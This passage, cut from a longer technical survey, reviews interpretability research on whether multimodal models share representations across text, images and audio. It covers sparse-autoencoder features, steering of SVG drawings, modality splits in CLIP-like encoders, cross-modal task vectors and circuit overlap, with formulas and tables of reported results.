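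An early encoding stage does not determine how later layers represent meaning. From the middle layers on, a model could represent images, sounds and words with the same meaning similarly, or keep their representations separate and combine their information through attention. Inkling-Small's boundary tokens would fit the second possibility. The 31 concepts could be used to test this directly, by checking whether the model's representation of a cow picture is more similar to that of a cow recording than to that of a siren recording at the same layer. Neither study reports this comparison.

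## Features that respond to the same concept in prose, code and pictures

In some sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries, a single feature responds to a concept in several data types. Others often have separate features for the same concept in images and in text, partly because of how researchers train the dictionary.

### Features that an autoencoder learned from text

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs with dictionaries of up to 34 million features to the hidden states of a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model that also accepts images. Although the SAEs were trained only on text, they found features that also responded to images. In its summary, Anthropic describes features that respond to pictures of a thing and to its name or description in many languages. The best known is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

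The SAEs were trained without images, so they could not have learned to group images with text in a way that the model itself does not, as an SAE trained on both might. The model's hidden states for images must therefore have a component along a direction that the model also uses for text.

Such a component does not make the hidden states close. A typical SAE computes a feature's activation as

activation = max(0, w · h + b)

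where h is the hidden state, w is the direction the feature responds to and b is a constant. In the earlier example with four vectors, a feature with w = (0, 0, 1) and b = 0 has an activation of 1 for both the word "dog" and the picture of a dog, and 0 for both cars. Yet the cosine similarity between the two dog vectors is only 0.04. The choice of layer may also have helped, since text-trained SAEs fitted image tokens poorly in the early layers of a small Gemma model.

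Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly, but the name can leave out much of what the feature responds to. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, points out that most of the inputs that activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature have nothing to do with the bridge. A strong response to photographs of the bridge is still good evidence of a link between the modalities.

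### One "eye" feature in drawings made of text

Wu and colleagues found that Python functions and their English descriptions often correspond too loosely to compare. Drawings written as text are easier to compare with prose because their parts have ordinary names. ASCII art draws with keyboard characters, while SVG is code that lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes experiments with both. The researchers call the results preliminary and ask readers to treat them like a colleague's presentation at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper.

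Researchers had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII and SVG, then removed every comment and description so that no written label could activate a feature. In Claude Haiku 3.5, they found one feature that responded to the eyes in both the ASCII face and the SVG face, and to prose about eyes in several languages.

The feature's response depended on context. An "@" sign alone did not activate it, but two "@" signs together with a single underscore and a forehead made of slashes did. In SVG, a small circle activated it only after a larger circle for the face. Moving the eyes above the rest of the drawing eliminated the response, even with a complete face below. The model had not yet processed a face when it reached the eyes.

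The researchers found the same pattern in the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a more complicated SVG drawing of a dog. Features for eyes, mouth and nose responded to the matching parts of the dog and also to the ASCII face. In a second dog, which a person had drawn, no nose feature responded because the code listed the nose before the eyes. The researchers then moved the nose after the eyes, which should hardly affect the finished picture, and a nose feature became active. The features therefore represent what the model can infer from the code so far rather than the finished drawing.

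The eye feature also responded weakly to the dog's ears and nose. When the researchers moved the lines for the mouth and tail away from the eyes, the mouth feature mistakenly responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. A fixed link between one piece of code and one body part would not produce this error. Anthropic leaves open whether the collar's shape or its position near the eyes was responsible. The effect of colour is also unclear, because the study lists circle colour among the cues that affect the eye feature but later describes the features as resilient to colour changes.

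### Turning a drawn smile into a frown

The researchers also tested whether features from prose could change a drawing. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. The mouth in the example is a curve from (30, 60) to (70, 60) that bends towards (50, 80). Vertical coordinates in SVG increase downwards, so the middle of the curve lies below its ends and forms a smile. Changing (50, 80) to (50, 60) would make the mouth straight, and changing it to (50, 40) would make it a frown.

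Without steering, the model drew another smile. The researchers then subtracted a feature they call "say smile", which makes the word "smile" more likely as the next token, and the model drew a frown in both SVG and ASCII art. At about half the strength, the SVG face had a straight mouth. Adding a "say cat" feature gave the face ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and adding "say wrinkles" gave it wrinkles. The researchers had found their steering features by checking which ones responded to ordinary sentences about a concept.

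The frown is stronger evidence than the eye feature's activations because it shows that a direction found in prose affects the code the model writes. The model had to change the shape of a curve, so a change in how likely it is to write the word "smile" cannot explain the result. Random damage is also unlikely to cause such specific and gradual changes. However, the study reports selected examples without success rates, so it does not show how reliably the method works.

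Steering worked better with features that promote a concept in the output than with features that respond to it in the input. A model may therefore use partly different features to recognise a smile and to draw one. The experiments also cover mostly concrete objects, in a type of code that describes pictures. They do not test whether a feature for sorting, for example, responds to both a sorting program and a sentence about sorting.

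### Dictionaries that divide images from text

Results differ for encoders such as CLIP. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the image and text embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They describe a small, stable dictionary of concepts that each belong to one modality, with "bridges" that connect them across modalities. Later papers call this a modality split, where an image of the sky activates one feature and the word "sky" activates another.

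Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, introduced a modality dominance score to sort features by how strongly each modality activates them. For feature k and m image–caption pairs,

R(k) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢₖ / (aᵢₖ + bᵢₖ)

where aᵢₖ is the feature's activation for image i and bᵢₖ is its activation for the caption. If a feature has an activation of 3 for an image and 1 for its caption, that pair contributes 0.75. Yan and colleagues call a feature image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average of all features, and text-dominant if it is more than one standard deviation below. They classify the rest as cross-modal.

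In CLIP, one image-dominant feature responded to repeated patterns and textures. One text-dominant feature responded to strong emotion, including exclamation marks and words such as "terrifying", but the images that activated it had little in common. A cross-modal feature responded to photographs and descriptions of people exercising or working. These examples fit Huh and colleagues' point that pictures and sentences carry some different information.

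Yan and colleagues found that most features were cross-modal, but this is partly because they counted any feature whose score was within one standard deviation of the average as cross-modal. If scores follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent fall in that range, whatever the average is. Most of CLIP's scores were below 0.5, so a feature could respond more to text than to images and still count as cross-modal. The score also measures only how strongly a feature responds to each modality, not whether it represents the same concept in both.

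Removing features from embeddings had small effects, but they support the division. Yan and colleagues removed groups of features from embeddings of images and descriptions of men and women, then measured how strongly the altered embeddings still matched the original gender label. For images, removing the image-dominant features lowered the average probability of that label from 0.834 to 0.785, compared with 0.828 for the text-dominant features and 0.815 for random ones. For text, removing the text-dominant features lowered it from 0.709 to 0.639, while removing the image-dominant ones did not change it.

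### One concept along two directions

A concept could have separate image and text features because the model represents it along different directions in each modality. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, make this argument (they are a different group from the Lee and colleagues who studied speech). They write the embedding x of an image and the embedding y of its caption as

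x = Σᵢ zᵢφᵢ and y = Σᵢ zᵢψᵢ

Here zᵢ is the strength of concept i, assumed to be the same for the image and the caption. The unit vectors φᵢ and ψᵢ are the concept's directions for images and text. Earlier methods for matching features across modalities assumed that φᵢ = ψᵢ.

To test that assumption, Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings from COCO. They measured how strongly the activations of each image feature correlated with those of each text feature across matching image-text pairs. A high correlation suggests that two features represent the same concept. For each pair of features, they computed the distance between their directions, φ and ψ, as 1 − cos(φ, ψ), which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles.

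The tests covered CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, each in two sizes. Pairs of features with higher correlations tended to have closer directions, but even at correlations of 0.8 or more, the distances between directions did not cluster near zero. An image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, or about 55 degrees. A pair of policeman features had a distance of 0.50, or 60 degrees.

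The two baseball directions have a good deal in common, since two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a distance near 1. Some of the remaining distance may come from the method, because an SAE's dictionary also varies with its random starting values. The distance between matched features from two SAEs trained on the same image embeddings would provide a baseline for this variation. With a correlation of 0.67, the two features could also differ in meaning. The image feature might respond to the look of a baseball field, for example, and the text feature to mentions of the game.

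The formula cannot distinguish these explanations. It assumes that an image and its caption have the same concept strengths, so any difference between their embeddings must come from the directions. A caption that omits the weather violates this assumption. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis relies on simplified assumptions.

If the directions do differ, a single SAE trained on both modalities has a reason to split concepts. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction, which is best when each direction has its own feature. If one feature has to cover both directions, its best direction lies halfway between them, and the share of squared length it misses is

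(1 − cos(φ, ψ)) / 2

For the baseball features, this is 0.42/2, or 21 per cent. A concept can therefore activate different features for images and text even when the model represents it similarly in both.

Lee and colleagues propose training separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and then pairing their features by correlation. The table compares this method with others on CLIP embeddings. Lee and colleagues used only the SAE activations for retrieval and classification.

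| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One SAE, with a reward for similar activations | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE, with a penalty for using different features | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, features unpaired | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, features paired by correlation | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

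The unpaired SAEs fail because their features are numbered arbitrarily, so feature 12 may stand for "sky" in one and "dog" in the other. Pairing the features corrects this without changing their directions. Pairing's advantage in retrieval depends on the settings. When each SAE could use 64 active features instead of 32, the penalty method ranked the right caption first 11.8 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for pairing. With a larger OpenCLIP model, pairing led only narrowly, by 27.4 per cent to 27.1.

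The paired features also worked for steering image embeddings. For each of 80 kinds of object, Lee and colleagues chose the text feature most associated with it, then added the direction of the paired image feature to embeddings of images without the object. The images nearest to the altered embeddings contained the object more often than those found with the other methods. This supports the view that text and image features are interchangeable after a conversion step, because a concept identified in text could guide a change to an image once the researchers knew the matching image direction.

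### Whether the split belongs to the model or the autoencoder

Dhimoïla and colleagues show how much the division can depend on the SAE. They assume that a shared concept has the same average squared activation for images as for text. They trained a standard SAE and an aligned one on the same embeddings from each of six CLIP-like models. The aligned SAE received a small reward when an image and its caption activated similar features.

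The two dictionaries reconstructed the embeddings almost equally well but divided the concepts differently. For the smaller CLIP model, the standard SAE explained 85.9 per cent of the variation in the embeddings and the aligned one 83.7 per cent. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared how much features active in both modalities contributed to the match between images and captions with how much features active in only one contributed. The ratio of the first to the second was 0.33 in the standard dictionary and 4.2 in the aligned one. The aligned dictionary had the higher ratio in all six models, by factors of 1.6 to 13.

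Reconstruction worsened only slightly, partly because the researchers chose the strongest reward that reduced the explained variation by less than five percentage points. Even so, two dictionaries can describe the same embeddings about equally well while one splits concepts by modality much more than the other. The number of split concepts therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

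Tests on artificial data suggest that a standard SAE can also miss shared concepts. When Dhimoïla and colleagues gave each shared concept the same direction in both modalities, the standard SAE recovered the pattern of feature use with 0.29 accuracy, compared with 0.52 for the aligned SAE. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the reward did not seem to create false shared features. Lee and colleagues, using a different kind of SAE and their own artificial data, found that a standard SAE worked well when the directions were identical. How often an SAE splits a shared direction may therefore depend on the type of SAE and the data.

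The aligned dictionaries separate shared content from modality-specific content better than the standard ones do, but not perfectly. Removing the single-modality features lowered the smaller CLIP model's retrieval score by 0.125 with the aligned dictionary and by 0.224 with the standard one. In the other five models, the drop with the aligned dictionary was at most 0.021. Some single-modality features in the smaller CLIP model evidently still help to match images with captions.

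A different change to the training had the opposite effect on the number of shared features. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, studied hidden states in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. They grouped the patches of each image into regions, using the patches' positions and the attention between them. Training penalizes their structured sparse autoencoder (SAE) when a feature is active in several regions or when the patches in one region activate many different features. The penalties apply only to images.

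The researchers had other Qwen models describe what activated each feature in images and in text, then judge whether the two descriptions were consistent. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for a standard SAE and the second is for the structured one. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Layer | Features with a description for both modalities | Share of these with consistent descriptions | Consistent features as a share of all described features |
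|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2%, 72.1% | 29.4%, 33.7% | 22.7%, 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0%, 48.2% | 32.7%, 36.6% | 25.2%, 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1%, 40.4% | 32.2%, 34.8% | 21.9%, 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6%, 54.9% | 30.8%, 31.9% | 20.2%, 17.5% |

Liao and colleagues emphasise that descriptions became more consistent at every layer. But fewer features responded to both modalities, so the share of all features with consistent descriptions fell at three of the four layers. As with the aligned SAE, changing the training changed the split between shared and single-modality features, even though the hidden states were the same.

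For about two-thirds of the features with descriptions for both images and text, the two descriptions were inconsistent. For example, one feature responded to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire". Some of the inconsistencies may come from the models that wrote and judged the descriptions, but a feature that responds to both images and text does not necessarily represent the same concept in each. Any count of cross-modal features based only on activation, including one based on the modality dominance score, can therefore include features that represent different concepts in images and text.

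The split is probably not just a product of the SAE. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions even without an SAE, and Lee and colleagues found different directions with SAEs that did not have to represent both modalities. But the SAE affects how many concepts appear split, so the proportion of shared features in one dictionary is weak evidence about the model. The Claude features avoid part of this problem because the SAEs were trained only on text and the steering experiments changed what the model drew.

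*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) also tested features by intervening in the model. The researchers took SAEs from text-only language models and trained them further on the text tokens of vision-language models built from those language models. They then selected features that responded to visual input and whose directions had changed most. In PaliGemma 2, removing a feature for "right side of" from the text tokens lowered accuracy on related questions about images by 30.6 percentage points, while accuracy on general questions about images changed by 0.3 points. This was the largest effect among the features listed, and the researchers chose the test questions from the examples that activated the feature most. The result shows that the model relies on this direction to answer spatial questions about images, but not that the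 original language model used the same direction for text.

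## Task vectors that carry from text to images

A feature for "eye" or "smile" represents part of an input's content. A model also has to represent the task, such as naming a country's capital, which can be the same whether the country appears as a word or a flag. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2025) tests whether a vision-language model represents the task alike in both cases by transferring the task's representation from a text prompt to an image.

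### How a task vector works

Suppose a prompt lists five countries with their capitals, in the form "Greece: Athens", but doesn't state the task, so the model has to infer it from the examples. A researcher copies the hidden state at the last colon from a middle layer. The researcher then gives the model a new prompt that contains only a picture of the French flag and a colon, and replaces the new colon's hidden state at the same layer with the copy. If the model answers "Paris", the copied state must have carried the task, and it is called a task vector.

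The task vector cannot contain the answer, because France was not in the text prompt. The later layers have to combine the task with what the model recognised in the picture. The experiment therefore tests only whether the state that summarises the examples is interchangeable between text and images. The model computes that state at a colon, which is a text token even when the examples are images.

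Hendel and colleagues (2023) had already found task vectors in language models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) provide evidence that language models normally rely on something similar for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They disabled two types of attention head in 12 language models. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it, while function-vector heads produce an encoding of the task. Learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models.

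### Text examples applied to images

Luo and colleagues designed six tasks: naming a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, and a food's colour or flavour. Each task had text and image examples, with flags representing countries in the images. They tested two adapter-based models, LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2, and Mantis-Fuyu, a version of the encoder-free model Fuyu. All three have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

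For each model, the researchers tried every layer on 30 validation samples per task and kept the one with the highest average accuracy. The best layer was near the middle in LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 and somewhat later in Mantis-Fuyu. They then tested that layer on 100 other samples per task, using five examples to form each vector. An answer counted as correct only if the first token the model generated matched the label exactly. The table gives average accuracy on image queries.

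| Source of the task | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Image examples in the prompt | not possible | 18% | 43% |
| Vector from image examples | not possible | 20% | 31% |
| Vector from text examples | 32% | 31% | 51% |

Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14 per cent on average, and more on tasks with few possible answers. On food flavours, LLaVA-1.5 scored 31 per cent with the text vector, the same as that strategy would. The capitals task is much better evidence because the most common answer is never right. Idefics2 named 3 per cent of capitals without any task information and 61 per cent with the vector.

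The text vector's advantage over image examples is less certain. In Idefics2, it comes from one task, giving the word for an animal's young, where the text vector scored 62 per cent and image examples in the prompt scored 12 per cent. Across the other five tasks, the text vector averaged 48 per cent and the image examples averaged 49 per cent.

### Why one vector can beat the whole prompt

Most surprisingly, the single vector did better than the text prompt it came from. In Idefics2, the vector raised average accuracy from 18 to 51 per cent and improved results on all six tasks. With the text examples in the prompt, the models often described the image or repeated the input. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models may ignore the text before the image. The task vector still forms while the model processes that text, but the model has trouble applying it to the image unless patching forces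 it to.

They also suggest why text examples can give a better vector than image examples. To learn the capitals task from flags, a model has to recognise each flag before it can work out the pattern, and mistakes make the task vector noisier.

Some of the vector's advantage over prompting may come from the format of the answer. A vector taken just before a one-word answer could encode "answer in one word" as well as the task, and the scoring penalises responses that begin any other way. But format alone could not produce the right capital. The vector also did better with the prompt layout recommended for Idefics2, scoring 54 per cent against 15 for the prompt.

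Prompting works much better when the text examples resemble descriptions of images. The researchers also tested Idefics2 on three questions about photographs, such as what a man is holding, using detailed machine-written descriptions as text examples. Accuracy was 63 per cent with the examples in the prompt and 69 per cent with the vector. The large gap between prompting and the vector on the original tasks may therefore be partly because a prompt that lists country names has little in common with a picture of a flag.

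### Whether the vector depends on its modality

Luo and colleagues also applied task vectors from image examples to text queries. If task vectors worked best within their own modality, scores would be higher when the examples and the query shared a modality.

| Examples and query | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text examples, text query | 34% | 65% |
| Text examples, image query | 31% | 51% |
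| Image examples, text query | 25% | 42% |
| Image examples, image query | 20% | 31% |

Vectors from text examples worked better than those from image examples for both types of query, and text queries were easier than image queries with both types of vector. With these two effects averaged out, it made almost no difference whether the vector and the query came from the same modality. In Idefics2, matched pairings averaged 48 per cent and crossed pairings 46.5 per cent. In Mantis-Fuyu, the averages were 27 and 28 per cent. This is good evidence that the vectors are interchangeable on these tasks, and the researchers did not need to rotate or convert them first.

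### Vectors from instructions

An instruction such as "The capital city of the country:" can also produce a task vector. In Idefics2, these vectors worked about as well as those from five text examples when the researchers ignored capitalisation, which an instruction does not convey. Averaging the two vectors raised accuracy by 18 per cent over the examples alone. The researchers think the instruction defines the task in general terms, while the examples show the form of the answer.

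Instruction vectors can also override a task already in the prompt. Luo and colleagues asked Idefics2 one question about an image and patched in the vector for another. GPT-4o then judged whether the answer attempted the new task. The answer did in 36 per cent of cases with questions about image content and 65 per cent with creative tasks, such as inventing a book title. Putting the new instruction in the system prompt instead gave rates of only 9 and 6 per cent. An answer counted as a success even if it was wrong or also covered the original task.

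### From a language model to the VLM built on it

The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 was built on the language model Vicuna, and Idefics2 on Mistral. Luo and colleagues gave the same text examples to each vision-language model and the language model it was built on. The cosine similarity between the two models' task vectors was 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna, and 0.89 for Idefics2 and Mistral. Mismatched vectors had a similarity of 0.58, so much of the raw similarity comes from a component that all task vectors share.

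When the researchers patched the language model's vectors into the VLM for image queries, accuracy was 37 per cent in LLaVA-1.5 and 52 per cent in Idefics2, slightly higher than with the VLMs' own text vectors. Nearly all of LLaVA's five-point gain came from two tasks, so it is safer to conclude that the two kinds of vector work about equally well. A vector from a model that never processed images can therefore set the task a VLM performs on an image. Murphy and Brostow had to rotate Llama's directions before Qwen3-VL could use them, but these vectors worked unchanged in a VLM that started from the language model's own weights.

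Two later studies moved other vectors from a base model into its VLM and obtained smaller effects. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) computed a vector for a broad concept, such as spatial relations, by averaging the language model's hidden states for words that express the concept and subtracting the average for other words in the same sentences. Adding this vector to the VLM's hidden states raised accuracy on questions about spatial relations from 76.0 to 83.3 per cent in the smaller of two PaliGemma 2 models and from 73.3 to 80.7 per cent in Idefics3. The best of 30 prompts changed accuracy by at most two points.

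The scores move in steps of two-thirds of a point, which suggests a test of 150 questions, so a gain of 7.3 points would be 11 questions. In PaliGemma, changing only the text tokens produced the whole gain, while changing only the image tokens added 2.7 points. Most of the benefit may therefore come from how the model processes the question.

*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning. Its vectors are the average difference between a base model's hidden states for an answer with and without worked-out reasoning before it. Vectors from text-only problems raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, from 25.0 to 26.6 per cent, and InternVL2.5's from 22.7 to 25.0. Across six benchmarks, base-model vectors gave the two models average gains of 1.7 and 1.2 points, compared with 0.9 and 0.5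 for vectors from the VLMs themselves.

The average similarity between the base model's and the VLM's reasoning vectors at matching layers was 0.87 for InternVL2.5 but only 0.53 for Qwen2.5-VL. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Luo and colleagues, because taking a difference removes much of the component that inflates raw similarities. Evidently, reasoning vectors can transfer between a base model and its VLM even when the two models' vectors are not nearly identical.

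### From input to task to answer

Luo and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the state at the last colon through Idefics2's layers. For the capitals task, the early layers gave a token for the colon, the middle layers gave words such as "headquarters" and "cities", and the last layers gave city names such as "Rome". The input dominated for roughly the first half of the layers, the task for the next 40 per cent and the answer for the last 10 per cent. The order was the same for text and image examples.

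The boundaries between these phases are approximate because the researchers compared the probabilities of only three chosen words, one each for the input, the task and the answer. A phase can look distinct even if some other word is more probable than all three. The most probable words at layer 18 are a better check. "Headquarters", "currency" and "species" came first on three tasks for both text and image examples. But on the flavour task, text examples gave "flavor" and "taste", while image examples gave "yes", "none" and "anger". This fits the suggestion that image examples produce noisier vectors.

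In a two-dimensional plot of vectors from layer 23, task vectors grouped mostly by task, while the hidden states of the words and images in the examples grouped by modality. A model can therefore represent the content of images and text differently while representing the task similarly. The patching results are stronger evidence for this than the plot.

### Later tests of learning from image examples

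Newer models also have trouble applying a task they have learned from images. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, presented the same puzzles as text and as images. Each puzzle contained one odd object, and the examples showed whether to answer with its colour or its shape. Without examples, accuracy was similar in both formats. With four examples, Gemma 3 12B scored 91.4 per cent on text and 72.9 on images, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 80.5 and 76.1.

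In the middle layers, each example's label attended mainly to the correct object in its image, even when the model later answered the query wrongly. The last token of the query barely attended to the examples until later layers, where this link between label and object had weakened. Wang and Li conclude that the models identify the task in the middle layers but don't reliably transfer it to the query. This resembles Luo and colleagues' explanation for failed prompts, although Wang and Li used image examples and did not extract a task vector.

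Their interventions only modestly support that conclusion. Spreading attention evenly over all image tokens reduced accuracy to near the level without examples in most models, and to zero in Gemma 3 27B, but this could also prevent a model from recognising the objects in the query. Strengthening the query's attention to the relevant parts of the examples improved accuracy by at most about one point.

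Apparent learning from image examples can also have simpler causes. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) cites studies that attribute it largely to text, prompt format, copying or majority voting. Patching a task vector into a query with no examples rules out direct copying from the prompt, though the vector could still encode a common answer.

### Harder tasks and audio

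Luo and colleagues tested three models from 2023 and 2024, mostly on simple mappings from a thing to one of its attributes. Their main scores depend on only the first token of the answer. They do not definitively explain why the shared task vectors arise, and patching cannot show whether the same attention heads carry out the task for text and images.

A single task vector works less well for some tasks, even within text. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), single vectors scored between 62 and 85 per cent on four types of task but 42 per cent on bijections, which are one-to-one mappings. Bijections were also the hardest type for ordinary prompts with three examples. For tasks with many image examples, *Where and What Matters* (2025) reports that inserting several vectors at selected layers and attention heads worked better than a single task vector on five datasets.

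Relations between objects in a picture are harder than attributes. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, gave models image examples of a relation such as "above", then asked which object stood in that relation to another. They built a function vector

v = Σⱼ āⱼ

where āⱼ is the average output of attention head j over prompts with the same relation, and the sum covers the ten heads that most increased the probability of the right answer. They added v to the last token's hidden state in a prompt without examples. On objects absent from the earlier images, Qwen3-VL scored 23.3 per cent with this vector and 21.3 with four examples in the prompt. Training the vector on 1,000 further images, with the model frozen, raised accuracy to 72.2 per cent. The model can evidently use a single vector for these relations, but the one it produces from examples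 is much less effective. The vectors came from image examples, so the study does not test transfer from text.

For audio, the evidence so far concerns behaviour and attention heads. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) tests a speech model with five examples and the same questions in spoken and written form, but does not move hidden states between speech and text. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) examines induction heads and claims to be the first to analyse their role in learning from spoken examples. Neither study tests whether a task vector from written examples works on a recording.

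## Different circuits for the same task in text and in images

A model could represent a task in the same way for text and images and still carry it out with different attention heads and neurons. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits that vision-language models use for the same task in each modality. A circuit is the small set of attention heads and neurons that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. The text and image circuits shared only 18 per cent of their components on average, but the parts that process the question and produce the answer were interchangeable between the two circuits.

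### Five tasks in two formats

In each task, the same question accompanies either a short text or an image.

| Task | Text version | Image version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven objects | A generated picture of objects | How many of one kind are there? |
| Arithmetic | A calculation such as "56 + 14" | The calculation in black type on white | What is the result? |
| Spatial order | The colours of four objects in a row | A computer-made scene with four objects | What colour is the third from the left? |
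| Factual recall | The name of an athlete, musician or landmark | A photograph | What sport does the athlete play? |
| Sentiment | The first 20 tokens of a scene description | A generated picture of the scene | Is it happy, sad or neutral? |

The models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B, all adapter-based. Gemma 3's language model was trained on images from the start, while Qwen2-VL's began as a text-only model. Average scores across the five tasks were 87 per cent on text and 75 on images for Qwen2-VL, 67 and 57 for Pixtral, and 89 and 73 for Gemma 3. All three averaged higher on text, but Pixtral did better with images on counting and spatial order. Pixtral also got only about a quarter of the arithmetic right in either format, so its arithmetic circuits come from a model that usually gets the answer wrong.

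The same question can require different work in text and in images. The model has to recognise an athlete in a photograph but is given the athlete's name in text. In the spatial task, the text lists the colours in order, so the model only has to pick the third, but with an image it must first locate the objects. The components that process the text are therefore almost certain to differ somewhat from those that process the image.

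### How to find and test a circuit

Nikankin and colleagues treat each attention head and each feed-forward neuron, at each token position, as a separate component. A researcher can test a component by replacing its activation with the one from a counterfactual prompt, which has the same form but a different answer. The component's effect is the resulting change in the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the counterfactual answer.

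Testing every component this way would take far too many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients:

E = |(a′ − a) × g|

Here, a is the component's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and g is the change in the logit difference per unit of activation. If a is 2, a′ is 5 and g is −0.5, replacing the activation should lower the logit difference by 1.5. The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes linearly with the activation, which is often untrue, so the researchers average g over five inputs between the counterfactual and the original. They then average E over many prompts and put the highest-scoring components in the circuit. Because E is an absolute value, components that push the model towards the wrong answer can also qualify.

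A faithfulness test checks whether the circuit is enough to do the task. The components in the circuit run normally, while all the others take their activations from the counterfactual prompt. Then

faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

where D_circuit is the logit difference in this test, D_full is that of the intact model, and D_none is the result when every component takes its counterfactual activation. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 6 and replacing everything gives −4. A circuit that gives 4 has recovered 8 of the 10 points, so its faithfulness is 80 per cent.

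The researchers used three-quarters of the prompts to find circuits and the rest to test them. For each task and modality, they kept the smallest circuit they found with faithfulness above 80 per cent. The text circuits contained between 1 and 20 per cent of a model's components and the image circuits between 3 and 20 per cent. Some may be larger than necessary, because their faithfulness was well above the threshold. Pixtral's circuit for factual recall from images, for example, reached 94.6 per cent.

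This method works only on simple prompts. Every answer had to be a single word or number, and every prompt had to fit a template with the same kind of token at each position. For factual recall, for instance, the researchers used only names with a fixed number of tokens. A component that always reads the fourth token could therefore help in these experiments but not when the same question is worded differently. When an answer had several tokens, the researchers scored only the first. The arithmetic circuits therefore explain how a model predicts the "7" in "70", which may take less calculation than predicting the whole number.

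### How much the circuits overlap

Nikankin and colleagues split each circuit into the components that act on the data (the short text or the image), on the question, and at the last token, where the model produces its answer. For each part, they divided the number of components shared by the text and image circuits by the number found in at least one of them. They then rescaled the result so that 0 per cent is the overlap of random circuits of the same sizes and 100 per cent is complete overlap. The overlap was almost zero for the data, 12 per cent for the question and 38 per cent for the answer. The data circuits had almost no heads or neurons in common even though the researchers ignored token positions for this part, since an image patch has no counterpart in a list of words.

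The result for the question is more surprising, because the question is worded the same in both versions. Its hidden states can still differ, because its tokens have taken information from a text in one version and an image in the other.

Differences in circuit size make the overlap look lower. Gemma 3's counting circuit contains 5 per cent of the model's components for text and 20 per cent for images. Even if the image circuit contained all of the text circuit, the overlap would be only 25 per cent, or about 22 per cent after correction. The limit could be higher for the question and the answer, because some of the size difference comes from images taking up more tokens. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing sets of equal size, the top 5 per cent of attention heads for finding information in text and in images.

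### Swapping parts of the circuits

Two circuits with few components in common could still perform the same function. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues replaced one part of a circuit with the matching part from the other modality and measured faithfulness again. In the text version of the counting task, for example, they kept the text circuit's components for the data and the answer but used the image circuit's components for the question. All other components were given counterfactual activations, as before.

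The researchers compared the resulting circuit with the original and with a circuit in which random components replaced the same part. They needed the random version because a part that contributes little could be replaced by anything without much loss. Swapping the question or answer parts had little effect on faithfulness in any task. Swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to the level seen with random components, even though they let the replacements act at every data position.

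The swap in this test changes only which components process the prompt normally, and moves no hidden state from an image to a text. It therefore shows that different components can do similar work, whereas the task-vector experiments showed that a hidden state from text can replace one from images.

The text and image circuits can overlap little and still function similarly if the model has spare components. Suppose ten attention heads can each carry the word "banana" from the question to the last token, and any five are enough. If the text circuit contains five of them and the image circuit contains the other five, the circuits don't overlap, but either set works. Nikankin and colleagues favour this explanation, which they call redundancy.

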